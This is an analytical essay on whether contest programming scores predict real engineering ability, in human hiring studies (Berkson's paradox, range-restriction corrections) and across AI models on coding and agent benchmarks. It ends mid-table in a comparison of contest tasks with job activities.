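Selection distorts a correlation most when the employer hires on a combination of the two things the researcher wants to compare. Suppose contest skill and job skill correlate at 0.40 among applicants, and a company can see both, adds them with equal weight and hires the top 10%. Many of the hires will be only just above the cut-off. If one of these has brilliant contest results, their job skill must be modest, or their total would be far higher. Anyone hired despite poor contest results must be very good at the job.

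The size of the effect follows from the sum and the difference of the two skills. If each has variance 1, their sum has variance 2 × (1 + 0.40) = 2.8 and their difference has variance 2 × (1 − 0.40) = 1.2. The correlation between the skills is the first variance minus the second, divided by the two added together:

(2.8 − 1.2) / (2.8 + 1.2) = 0.40.

Hiring the top 10% on the sum leaves 17% of its variance, or 0.474. If the skills follow a joint normal distribution, the difference is independent of the sum and keeps its variance of 1.2. Among the hires, the correlation is therefore

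(0.474 − 1.2) / (0.474 + 1.2) = −0.43.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Hiring the top half on the same sum already gives a correlation of −0.08, so the employer need not be extremely selective. The correlation among the top 10% stays positive only if the correlation among applicants exceeds 0.71.

Equal weights are an extreme case for a company that cares only about job skill. If job skill counts fully and contest skill counts for less, the top 10% look like this:

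| Weight on contest skill (job skill = 1) | Correlation among hires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.36 |
| 1 | −0.43 |

With a correlation of 0.40 among applicants, a company that ignored contests when hiring would find a weak positive correlation among its staff. Giving contests a weight of just one tenth would be enough to hide that correlation.

### Google's contest winners

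In a talk on how computers learn, Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, described how the company had applied machine learning to its own hiring. In the resulting model, winning programming contests lowered a person's predicted job performance, which surprised Norvig. Norvig suggested that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while the job rewards people who go slowly and make sure things are right. Bloggers cited this as a reason not to hire competitive programmers.

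Bernhardsson (2015), in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job*, attributed the negative correlation to selection instead. In the simulations, contest skill had a slight positive correlation with "what really matters". When the company made perfect hiring decisions, the correlation among its hires was almost 0.2. It turned negative when the company gave contests too much weight, and positive again when the company reduced the weight. Bernhardsson concluded that real companies should still give contests some weight, because they see only a rough proxy for job skill and should consider anything that correlates positively with job skill.

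Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, compared Google to a basketball team that hires half its players from a list of the country's highest jumpers and uses scouts to find the rest. The jumpers will be the worst players on the team, even though jumping is useful in basketball. Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's contest, Code Jam, had some evidence that the company did overvalue contests in the early 2000s. Google hired Furrow, who had no experience, as an intern after one phone interview because of a physics degree and a good Code Jam result.

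Furrow also doubted that the study had measured contest success. The model recorded only whether someone had taken part in contests, so the winner of a major international tournament got the same label as someone who had lost in an easy regional round. A feature can also get a negative score in such a model without being negatively correlated with the outcome. Furrow had once worked on a system for predicting ad clicks that subtracted 10% when the user and advertiser were both in Germany. This was perhaps because another feature, a German user seeing a German word, already added 20%, and the two together still made a click more likely.

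Norvig later withdrew the claim in a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Norvig wrote that the correlation had held in a small initial data set, "but after gathering more data, the correlation went away". Norvig concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can make up a story about each.

That makes chance a better explanation than selection here. If selection had caused the negative correlation, it would have persisted in more data from the same kind of employees. Bernhardsson showed in simulations that selection could have produced the result, but also pointed out that adjusting the settings can produce almost any correlation. Norvig gave no figures for either data set, so the size of the original correlation and the precision of the later one are unknown.

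One reader asked Norvig whether it was now fair to say that contest performance does not correlate with job performance. Among Google's employees, there was apparently no detectable correlation, but this is weak evidence about applicants. As the table of weights shows, if a company gives contests a small weight in hiring, the correlation can be near zero among its staff even when it is 0.40 among applicants. Another reader made the same objection to Google's report that university grades and test scores hardly predicted performance. People whom Google hired despite poor grades presumably had other strengths.

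### The dispute over corrections

Researchers raise a validity to correct for range restriction, and the right amount depends on U, which most studies do not report. The estimated validity of mental ability tests has fallen from 0.51 to 0.31, and the main issue behind the drop is whether researchers had used values of U that were far too high.

In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those who got the job, so they can compare the spread of scores in both groups. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the company and never see the applicants' scores. Researchers therefore took an average U from the predictive studies and applied it to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues objected that about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and that employees in those studies had almost never been hired on the basis of the test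 being studied.

Selection in concurrent studies is thus indirect, and it barely narrows the spread of test scores unless the hiring method closely resembles the test. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between different hiring methods. If a company hires the top 30% of applicants on a method that correlates at 0.50 with the test, test scores keep 90% of their spread, and U is 1.11. A meta-analysis of ability tests in Europe had used a U of 1.61, which raised its estimate from 0.40 to 0.62, although 78% of its studies were concurrent.

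Even for the predictive studies, that U was doubtful. About half of the values behind it were calculated from hiring rates by assuming that the employer had hired on the test alone. Sackett had checked this assumption at 174 American colleges that used the SAT, an admissions test. They made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would give a U of 1.54 if they had selected on the SAT alone. The actual U was 1.2, because the colleges also considered other things.

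The 0.51 for mental ability comes from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of hundreds of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the US Employment Service ran. For jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation was 0.28. Correcting for errors in supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction with a U of 1.5 raised it to 0.51. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores instead. But a pool that includes both accountants and labourers varies more than the applicants for either job.

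Sackett and colleagues calculate that a U of 1.5 would require employers to have hired only the top 5% on something that correlated at 0.80 with the test. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a U of 1.06, which would raise a correlation of 0.36 to 0.38. Sackett and colleagues decided to make no range correction for ability tests because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. Removing Hunter's range correction accounts for 0.15 of the total drop of 0.20, and including other jobs and other studies accounts for the rest.

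Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged the reasoning for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) developed this challenge in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, arguing that range restriction differs between tests. Employees' scores typically have about 90% of the applicants' spread on personality measures but only about 70% on ability tests. They also think the hiring method can resemble the test far more closely than Sackett and colleagues allow. If an employer hires on the sum of an interview and an ability test, the sum correlates with the ability test at 0.71 even when the two parts are unrelated, and at 0.87 when they correlate at 0.50.

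Their other main argument is that predictive and concurrent studies find similar correlations, which suggests that range restriction affects both to about the same degree. If so, a U from predictive studies would suit concurrent ones too. But similar correlations could also mean that restriction is mild in both. Oh and colleagues themselves note that few predictive studies involve direct selection, and the SAT figures show how much smaller U can be when an institution also considers other things.

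*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) adds that education, interviews and people's own choice of jobs sort them by ability long before any test, so there is good reason to expect employees to vary less in ability than the general population. But employers choose among applicants, and much of this sorting has happened by the time people apply. A 1994 study found that applicants for a particular job varied about 10% less on ability tests than applicants in general. Oh and colleagues accept the point and propose taking the national figures for applicants and reducing them to account for it.

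In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. They accept that restriction can be large in concurrent studies, but consider this uncommon. Sackett and colleagues had earlier described the conditions for large restriction as a correlation above 0.70 between the hiring method and the test, and an employer who takes 10% of applicants or fewer.

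Later research mostly supports their view that the old corrections were too large. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attributed overestimates for mental ability tests to using national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared existing consumers with applicants at two large financial institutions, using the same test and outcome for both. The two groups' correlations did not differ significantly. Correcting those for existing consumers would probably have made them too high, though the study did not cover employees.

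Still, leaving out the correction may cause a larger error than Sackett and colleagues suggest. They judge the error mainly by how much selection narrows the spread of test scores, but in the interview example the correlation fell by a fifth while the spread hardly changed. They estimated the largest plausible effect of indirect selection with a newer formula, Case IV, which assumes that whatever the employer hired on affects performance only through the ability the test measures. Carretta and Ree think this condition may be impossible to meet, and a structured interview would not meet it because it also picks up social skills and experience.

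The next table shows what different assumptions imply for mental ability tests. The middle rows correct 0.31 using the formulas above. The last column gives the chance that someone who scores in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job.

| Assumption | Estimated validity | Top half on the job |
|---|---|---|
| No range restriction (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Every employer hired the top half on a structured interview | 0.36 | 62% |
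| Employees kept 70% of the spread in every study | 0.42 | 64% |
| Hunter's correction, medium-complexity jobs | 0.51 | 67% |

The 0.51 is hard to defend because it depends on a value of U that later studies of the same test did not find. The true average for the older studies is probably somewhat above 0.31, and the 0.42 that follows from Oh and colleagues' figure for ability tests looks like a generous upper limit. The difference affects the ranking of methods, because mental ability tests are well behind structured interviews at 0.31 but match the interviews' uncorrected figure at 0.42. The interview figure would need some correction too.

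Both sides would correct a single company's study for selection if it had the applicants' scores. An employer who wants to know whether contest results predict good engineering could therefore keep every applicant's contest results, including those of people it rejects, along with the scores it used to choose among them.

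## How contest and agent scores correlate across models

Employers can't measure the job performance of applicants they reject, but AI researchers can run a contest benchmark and an engineering benchmark on any model they have access to, including models nobody would put to work, and correlate the scores. Few have published such correlations for coding, and the results depend heavily on which models they chose.

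### Ten models before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds. The second, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Post-training is expensive, so a developer with several base models would like to know beforehand which one will make the best agent. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing coding benchmarks can predict this. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains models.

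The study compared ten base models' scores on short coding benchmarks with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects. For each problem, an agent has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. The finished models solved between 38.8% and 80.6% of the problems. In a second agent benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, agents carry out tasks on the command line. The table gives Spearman correlations.

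| Benchmark (base model) | What the model does | SWE-bench Verified | Approximate 95% interval | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes a short function | −0.394 | −0.82 to 0.31 | −0.571 |
| MBPP | Writes a short function | 0.091 | −0.57 to 0.68 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval-I | Finds an input that gives a stated output | 0.394 | −0.31 to 0.82 | 0.201 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves contest problems | 0.455 | −0.24 to 0.84 | 0.383 |
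| CRUXEval-O | Predicts a program's output | 0.758 | 0.25 to 0.94 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench | Completes code that depends on other files | 0.830 | 0.42 to 0.96 | 0.505 |

Yu and colleagues give no intervals, so the 95% intervals in the table come from Fisher's approximation, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.38 for ten models. LiveCodeBench's correlation of 0.455 becomes a z of 0.49, with a 95% interval of −0.25 to 1.23, which converts back to correlations of −0.24 to 0.84. The true intervals are slightly wider for rank correlations.

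The contest benchmark could therefore predict agent scores about as well as RepoBench does, or not at all. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.46 means that the better of two models on LiveCodeBench will also be the better agent 65% of the time. The ends of the interval correspond to 42% and 82%. The gap between HumanEval and RepoBench is probably real, since their intervals don't overlap, although the best of six results is usually partly due to luck.

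Agent benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. In the scores that Yu and colleagues list, the ten finished models' rankings on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench have a correlation of 0.83. Kimi K2, for example, comes fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench. RepoBench, run before post-training, predicted the SWE-bench Verified ranking as well as Terminal-Bench scores from the finished models did. RepoBench and most of the other benchmarks predicted the Terminal-Bench ranking much less well, so how well a benchmark predicts agent performance depends on which agent benchmark is used to measure it.

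The study's main limitation is that it compares contest scores from base models with agent scores from finished models. A base model's LiveCodeBench score misses much of the contest skill that models acquire in post-training, when they learn to reason at length. Yu and colleagues could not measure both skills at the base stage because base models can rarely operate an agent's tools. When they ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, five solved nothing. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, solved 20.2%, although its finished version ranks only fourth of the six.

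Each laboratory also did its own post-training, and good post-training may have raised the score of a mediocre base model. To check, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training. These models then solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2% for the public versions. The order stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring, but these three models' scores were already far apart. The top three of the ten models are within 2.6 points of each other, so differences in post-training could easily determine their order.

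### Narrow groups, ceilings and weak relationships

A low correlation can have several causes, which need different remedies. The range restriction formula from the previous section may help if the models are too similar, but not if scores bunch near a test's maximum or if contest and agent scores are unrelated.

The formula gives an absurd result for HumanEval, whose Pearson correlation with SWE-bench Verified was −0.369. If base models in general vary 2.5 times as much as these ten, the corrected correlation is −0.70. That would mean that, across all models, those worse at writing short functions make much better agents, yet a model that can't write a function can't repair a large program either. The formula extends the trend among ten fairly capable models to much weaker ones, where it evidently doesn't hold. The negative correlation more likely comes from chance, a ceiling effect or differences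 in training.

A ceiling makes the scores themselves less informative. In the Rasch model, one more unit of skill raises a test-taker's success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, that gain in skill adds 38 correct solutions in the middle of the scale but only five near the top, and a difference of five can easily be luck. If a ceiling has reduced the correlation to zero, the range restriction formula can't restore it. Only harder problems help, but they can be too hard. In the 2025 *LiveCodeBench Pro* study, none of the twenty models solved a problem in the hard tier, so their scores on that tier were identical.

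Bunched scores alone can't explain MBPP's correlation of 0.091, although Yu and colleagues suspect they do. The ten models scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, but their RepoBench scores were even closer together, between 73.2% and 82.8%, and RepoBench had the highest correlation of all. MBPP also has 500 problems, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is small enough to easily tell the best of these models from the worst. The likelier explanation is a weak relationship between writing short functions at the base stage and working as an agent later, though with ten models the true correlation could still be as high as 0.68.

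Researchers can tell a ceiling effect from a weak relationship by splitting the contest benchmark in half. If the odd-numbered and even-numbered problems rank the models in much the same order, the benchmark is measuring something consistently, and a low correlation with agent scores means that what it measures matters little for agent tasks. If the two halves rank the models differently, the differences between the models' scores are mostly noise.

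Ceiling effects are a bigger concern for finished models. Half the entries on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench leaderboard score between 80% and 91%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard has the same problem and can no longer rank its top entries. When the best models score close together on both tests, the correlation among them can be near zero even if contest skill and engineering skill are perfectly correlated.

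### Old and new models in one group

The opposite distortion is easier to overlook because it produces impressive figures. Take a correlation of 0.46 among similar models, close to the LiveCodeBench result. If the formula's assumptions hold, the correlation in a group 2.5 times as varied will be

(0.46 × 2.5) / √(1 − 0.46² + 0.46² × 2.5²) = 0.79.

Adding a wider range of models, most simply by including some from a few years ago, does not strengthen the link between the two skills.

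Scores on unrelated benchmarks can correlate across models because developers improved both skills over time, so newer models do better on both. Suppose that release date explains half of the variance in scores on a chess benchmark and half on a translation benchmark, and that the two have nothing else in common. Each correlates with release date at √0.5, or 0.71, so they correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50.

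Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database. Across 15 benchmarks, the typical correlation is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or maths, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Models' rankings on a coding benchmark are therefore almost as similar to their rankings on a maths benchmark as to those on another coding benchmark. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. Its data for one measure run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher.

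Anyone who knows the models' release dates can remove their effect on the correlation. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and release date explains half of the variance in each, the correlation among models of the same age is (0.79 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.58. A company choosing between this month's models needs this lower figure. The higher figure is useful for guessing from contest results how much better the next generation will be at engineering, as long as developers continue to improve both skills together.

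### The missing figure for finished models

Nobody appears to have published the correlation between a contest benchmark and an agent benchmark run on the same finished models, all of similar age. Epoch AI reports median correlations over many pairs of benchmarks. Developers each report scores for a few of their own models, and they set up their agents in different ways.

The closest substitute is *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which aims to replace expensive agent benchmarks with cheap questions. It covers 14 models, four agent benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, and 19 cheaper benchmarks including HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. *PACE* estimates that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 and a LiveCodeBench problem costs about five cents.

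From this pool they selected some questions because the results tracked the agent scores closely across models, and others because they also captured the main differences between models across the whole pool. They then used a regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers. To test the method, they left out one model at a time and predicted its score from the others. With a proxy of 100 questions, the average error was under 4 percentage points, the rank correlation was above 0.80, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time.

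Short questions can therefore predict agent scores, at least on these benchmarks. This doesn't show that contest problems alone can, because the question pool also covers planning, tool use, debugging, instruction following and finding code in a project. Song and colleagues also chose the questions that predicted best, whereas a contest score depends on whatever problems the organisers picked. The 14 models may also differ enough in overall strength that many different sets of questions would predict their agent scores.

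*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found consistently weak correlations between ten models' scores on ordinary long-text benchmarks and their performance as agents in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. This is a reason to doubt that reading a long text predicts managing a long task. However, the paper correlated the absolute gaps between pairs of models, ignoring which model was ahead, and this probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. For normally distributed scores, two tests that correlate at 0.50 would show a correlation of only 0.22 by this method.

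### One general ability or several

If a single ability lay behind all benchmark scores, contest results would be a fair guide to performance on other benchmarks, including engineering ones. There is some evidence for this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Psychologists find the same pattern in people's test scores and explain it by a general factor.

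*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is a more detailed analysis of results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models under the same conditions. It covers 96 model configurations with complete scores on twelve benchmarks; the same model can appear more than once with different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or agentic work, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.79.

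Zhu used factor analysis, which explains correlations between scores by a few hidden variables, called factors, that raise or lower several scores together. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data of the same shape would usually produce. Only the largest factor passed, with a size of 9.53 against a cut-off of 1.79. The next had a size of 0.91 against a cut-off of 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

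Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this main factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell 14.9 points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data can't establish how much of the apparent general ability is progress over time.

The three-factor version gives some evidence of a separate agentic skill. With release dates removed, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GDPval depend mostly on one factor, with loadings (the weights that link benchmarks to factors) of 1.01 and 0.84. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, has a loading of only 0.26 on that factor and 0.61 on one it shares with academic tests, so it apparently doesn't group with the agent tasks even though it tests coding. Zhu treats the pattern as exploratory because the rule supported only one factor. The set also contained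 no contest benchmark.

Zhu then hid each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Release date and model size alone explained 46%. With the linear methods, which fitted best, the gain from using three factors was small but statistically clear. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. The scores therefore probably reflect more than a single general ability, even though no second factor passed the test.

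This 81% success rate doesn't show how well contest scores alone predict agent scores, because the predictors included other agent tasks. For example, Zhu predicted Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores partly from a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks. The predictions would also be less useful for comparing similar models. The typical error was 0.43 standard deviations of the full group's scores. In a group whose scores varied 2.5 times less, the standard deviation would be 0.40 on the same scale, so an error of that size would be larger than the typical difference between a model and the group's average.

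Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why one factor dominates, and benchmark correlations would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so developers can't improve a model at one without improving it at the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each.

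Epoch AI's analysis found a general component that explains about half of the variance in benchmark scores, and a weaker second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on the second component are better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than their overall level would suggest. They are mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini are among the lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefit apparently did not extend fully to maths. This is slight evidence for the "contingent world", in which skills correlate because developers work on many of them at once.

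If the correlation is deep, a jump in contest scores would mean a jump in engineering ability too. But a contingent correlation lasts only as long as developers invest in both, and a lab that trained hard for contests alone could produce a model that excelled at them but was no better at repairing software.

### What else should correlate

Factor analysis finds that scores move together but doesn't identify the shared ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends that researchers decide what the ability is before they build a test. A nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, describes how an ability should relate to other abilities and to observable tasks. A test is valid to the extent that its results show these relations.

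Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this does little to clarify what an ability such as reasoning consists of.

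Borsboom objects to networks because few psychological terms can be identified by their relations alone. Freiesleben replies that models can easily be given another benchmark, whereas people are hard to test on many abilities at once. Freiesleben would base the first draft of the network on theories of human ability, partly so that words like "reasoning" keep their usual meaning, but accepts that the network for language models may turn out different.

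For autonomous software capability, such a network might predict that project-repair scores correlate more closely with scores on command-line work and on finding faults in unfamiliar code than with contest scores, after controlling for release date. Researchers could test each prediction. If contest scores tracked advanced maths much better than they tracked project repair or command-line work, they would be better described as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

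A high correlation doesn't establish what a test measures. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) turned records of agents and people solving problems into multiple-choice and text-completion questions for base models. Scores on these questions predicted finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores much better than scores on EvalPlus, a stricter combination of HumanEval and MBPP. Yu and colleagues later audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice software questions and judged 43.2% invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or another answer was just as good. Yet across the ten models in their study, the benchmark's software score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified. This score can help a developer choose a base model, but it is poor evidence that the model can tell a good software fix from a bad one.

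### Whether human validities carry over

There is little data on models, and the test validities that psychologists have found for people may not apply to them. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue against giving AI systems human tests and reading the scores as human traits. Psychologists select and score a test's questions using data from a particular population. The results are meaningful for other populations only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of giving each pattern of answers, whichever group they belong to.

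Contest results give a reason to doubt that a rating means the same thing for models and people. Olympiad medallists who reviewed o3-mini's failures found that it made more errors in algorithmic logic than people with similar ratings, but fewer in turning an algorithm into code. The same rating therefore reflected a different mix of strengths, so an employer can infer little about what else the model can do from what people with that rating can usually do.

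This argument has a limit. Prediction does not require invariance, so contest scores could predict engineering performance among models even if they measured something quite different in people. Researchers would then have to estimate the validity from data on models, because the guess of 0.2 to 0.4 for human engineers would not help.

The recent meta-analysis of mental ability tests covered 40,740 people, while NVIDIA's comparison covered ten models. Estimating a correlation of 0.46 to within 0.10 would take about 240 independent models, and models are rarely independent. NVIDIA's ten include three from its own Nemotron family and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Related models share training data and methods, so they tend to score similarly on both tests. If the ten count as only seven independent models, one for each developer, the interval for LiveCodeBench widens to between −0.45 and 0.90.

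An old validity study remains a fair guide for job applicants because they learn to program in much the same way each year. It may not hold for models, because developers may train the next one by a new method that raises contest scores without raising engineering skill, or the reverse. Psychologists' formulas still apply to models, but researchers need to recheck each test's validity whenever the training changes.

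### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic has given the same take-home test to many job applicants and to its own models. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance team, describes designing the test in two weeks for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Candidates had four hours, later two, to reduce the number of clock cycles a slow program needed on a simulated chip. They worked in their own editors and could use AI.

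The test was much closer to a work sample than to a contest puzzle. Candidates had to understand an existing system, and in the first version they also had to find a bug. Over 1,000 people took it, and Anthropic hired dozens of them.

Hume calls the test predictive. An early candidate who scored far above the rest soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, with few credentials besides a strong test result. Employers usually have this kind of anecdotal evidence. Hume gives no correlation, and Anthropic hired these people partly because of their scores.

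Claude Opus 4 then produced a faster program than almost all the candidates had managed in four hours. Hume made the test harder, but Claude Opus 4.5 caught up within months. In an ordinary session, it got down to 1,790 cycles, about equal to the best human result in two hours, which came from a candidate who had made heavy use of Claude 4. In Anthropic's test system, which lets a model use more computing power, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours, beating every candidate under the time limit. With unlimited time, the fastest human program was still well ahead of Claude's best, which took 1,363 cycles. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.

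The ordinary session wasn't fully autonomous. The model passed Anthropic's threshold for candidates in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people did, that the chip's memory made further progress impossible. It found the trick for getting around this limit only after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, so the final score doesn't measure independent work alone.

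If a high score on the test had indicated the same abilities in Opus 4.5 as it had in people, the model should have been at least as good a performance engineer as anyone Anthropic had hired through it. According to Hume, the engineers still had plenty to do: difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume doesn't report a trial of Opus 4.5 on that work, so the case doesn't show that the model would have failed at it, but the company evidently did not treat the score as proof that the model would succeed.

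Hume's first replacement, based on a real optimisation problem from work at Anthropic, stopped working as a test once Opus 4.5 had more time to think. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with that problem, so the model had probably seen plenty of relevant material in training. The current test consists of puzzles with a tiny, heavily restricted set of instructions, modelled on a series of programming games. It resembles a contest more than the job. Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but this is evidence about people rather than models.

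## What contest tasks leave out of software work

Hume replaced a hiring test that resembled the job with puzzles that don't, because Claude had caught up with the candidates on the original test. An employer can accept this, since most people who solve the puzzles have worked or studied as programmers and can do much of the rest of the job. Nobody can assume the same of a model, so it matters which parts of the work a contest-style task leaves out.

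### Too narrow and too broad

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two main threats to a test's validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the ability it is meant to measure, as a driving test in an empty car park would. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also differ for reasons unrelated to that ability. Messick thought every test suffers from both.

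Differences unrelated to the skill being tested can raise or lower scores. For example, difficult texts in a history exam lower the marks of poor readers who know their history. A model that saw a contest problem in training gets a score that is too high.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how people use the score. Messick points out that if the history exam is only used to predict success in something that also requires reading, the difficult texts do no harm. Similarly, a company choosing between two models needn't worry about what contests measure, as long as the model with the higher score is also better at software engineering. But someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a whole software job needs a test that covers that job.

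### How developers spend their time

Hiring researchers find out what a test misses by comparing it with a job analysis. To make one, they interview or observe people in the job, list its tasks, and ask a larger group how often each task comes up and how much depends on doing it well.

Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, studied how software developers at Microsoft spend their time, although their aim was to understand satisfaction and productivity rather than to build a test. They interviewed 12 developers, drew up a list of 16 activities, and then asked 484 developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each in the past week. Meetings and communication took about 12% of the time, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. The list also included documentation, security work, customer support and mentoring.

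Only 8% of the invited developers completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time. But other surveys also find that coding takes up a small part of the week. Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses at Microsoft for *Today was a Good Day*. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) reports that coding took 17% of what those respondents called a typical workday, and 18% to 20% for engineers working from home. For *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021) asked 192 engineers in several countries about the same 15 activities. The average share of time spent on each activity correlated at 0.84 with the Microsoft results, so the pattern is not limited to Microsoft.

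The figure depends on how coding is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two recent industry surveys that put it at 16%. It also cites a study in which the figure exceeded 60% because coding included debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) used logging software instead of a survey to record 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies for 3,148 working hours, excluding meetings. The developers spent about 58% of that time trying to understand programs, by reading code, inspecting a program as it ran, or looking things up in documents and on the web. The share was higher in projects already in use than in those still under development. This result is compatible with the surveys, because a developer who reports an hour of coding or debugging may have spent most of it reading.

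The hours engineers spend on an activity are a poor measure of its importance, particularly for AI models. A model can read in a minute what takes an engineer a day, and it doesn't need mentoring. For autonomous work, the important measure is how often a job fails because one activity went wrong, and time-use studies don't record this. They do show which activities a test of the whole job would have to include.

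### What a contest problem exercises

Contest organisers have already worked out what is wanted, so the problem statement contains everything a contestant needs, although it is long and contestants can easily fail by misreading it. The customer's message about wrong invoices lacked some of the information the engineer needed. The engineer also had to find the relevant lines in a large program written by other people, whereas a contestant starts with an empty file.

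Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, divide software design into architecture, user interfaces, databases and algorithms. Contestants practise algorithm design to a level that few jobs require, but they rarely have to divide a large system into parts or guess which part will need to change next year. Implementation is the only activity that contests exercise fully, though usually for a short, self-contained program.

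Contests involve only some of the work of testing. A wrong submission can incur a penalty, so contestants try awkward inputs before submitting, but they never have to decide what the correct behaviour should be or write tests for colleagues to use later. Some Codeforces rounds also award points for finding an input that breaks a rival's program, which is close to code review, but benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench use only the problems and omit this exercise. No contest includes maintenance, since nobody changes the program afterwards.

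Contests test recovery from mistakes only in part. A contestant whose program fails has to find the fault, as OpenAI's system did at the AtCoder final, and debugging is the part of everyday work that most resembles a contest. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021) found that developers focused more on the code when debugging than during other programming work. They used the issue tracker, a shared list of bugs and requests, three times as often during that other work. But a contest grader reports a failure within seconds, while an engineer who gets the rounding on invoices wrong may hear about it from the tax office a year later, and then has to correct the invoices as well as the program.

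| Activity | In the invoice job | In a contest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | Asking which rounding method the law requires | No |
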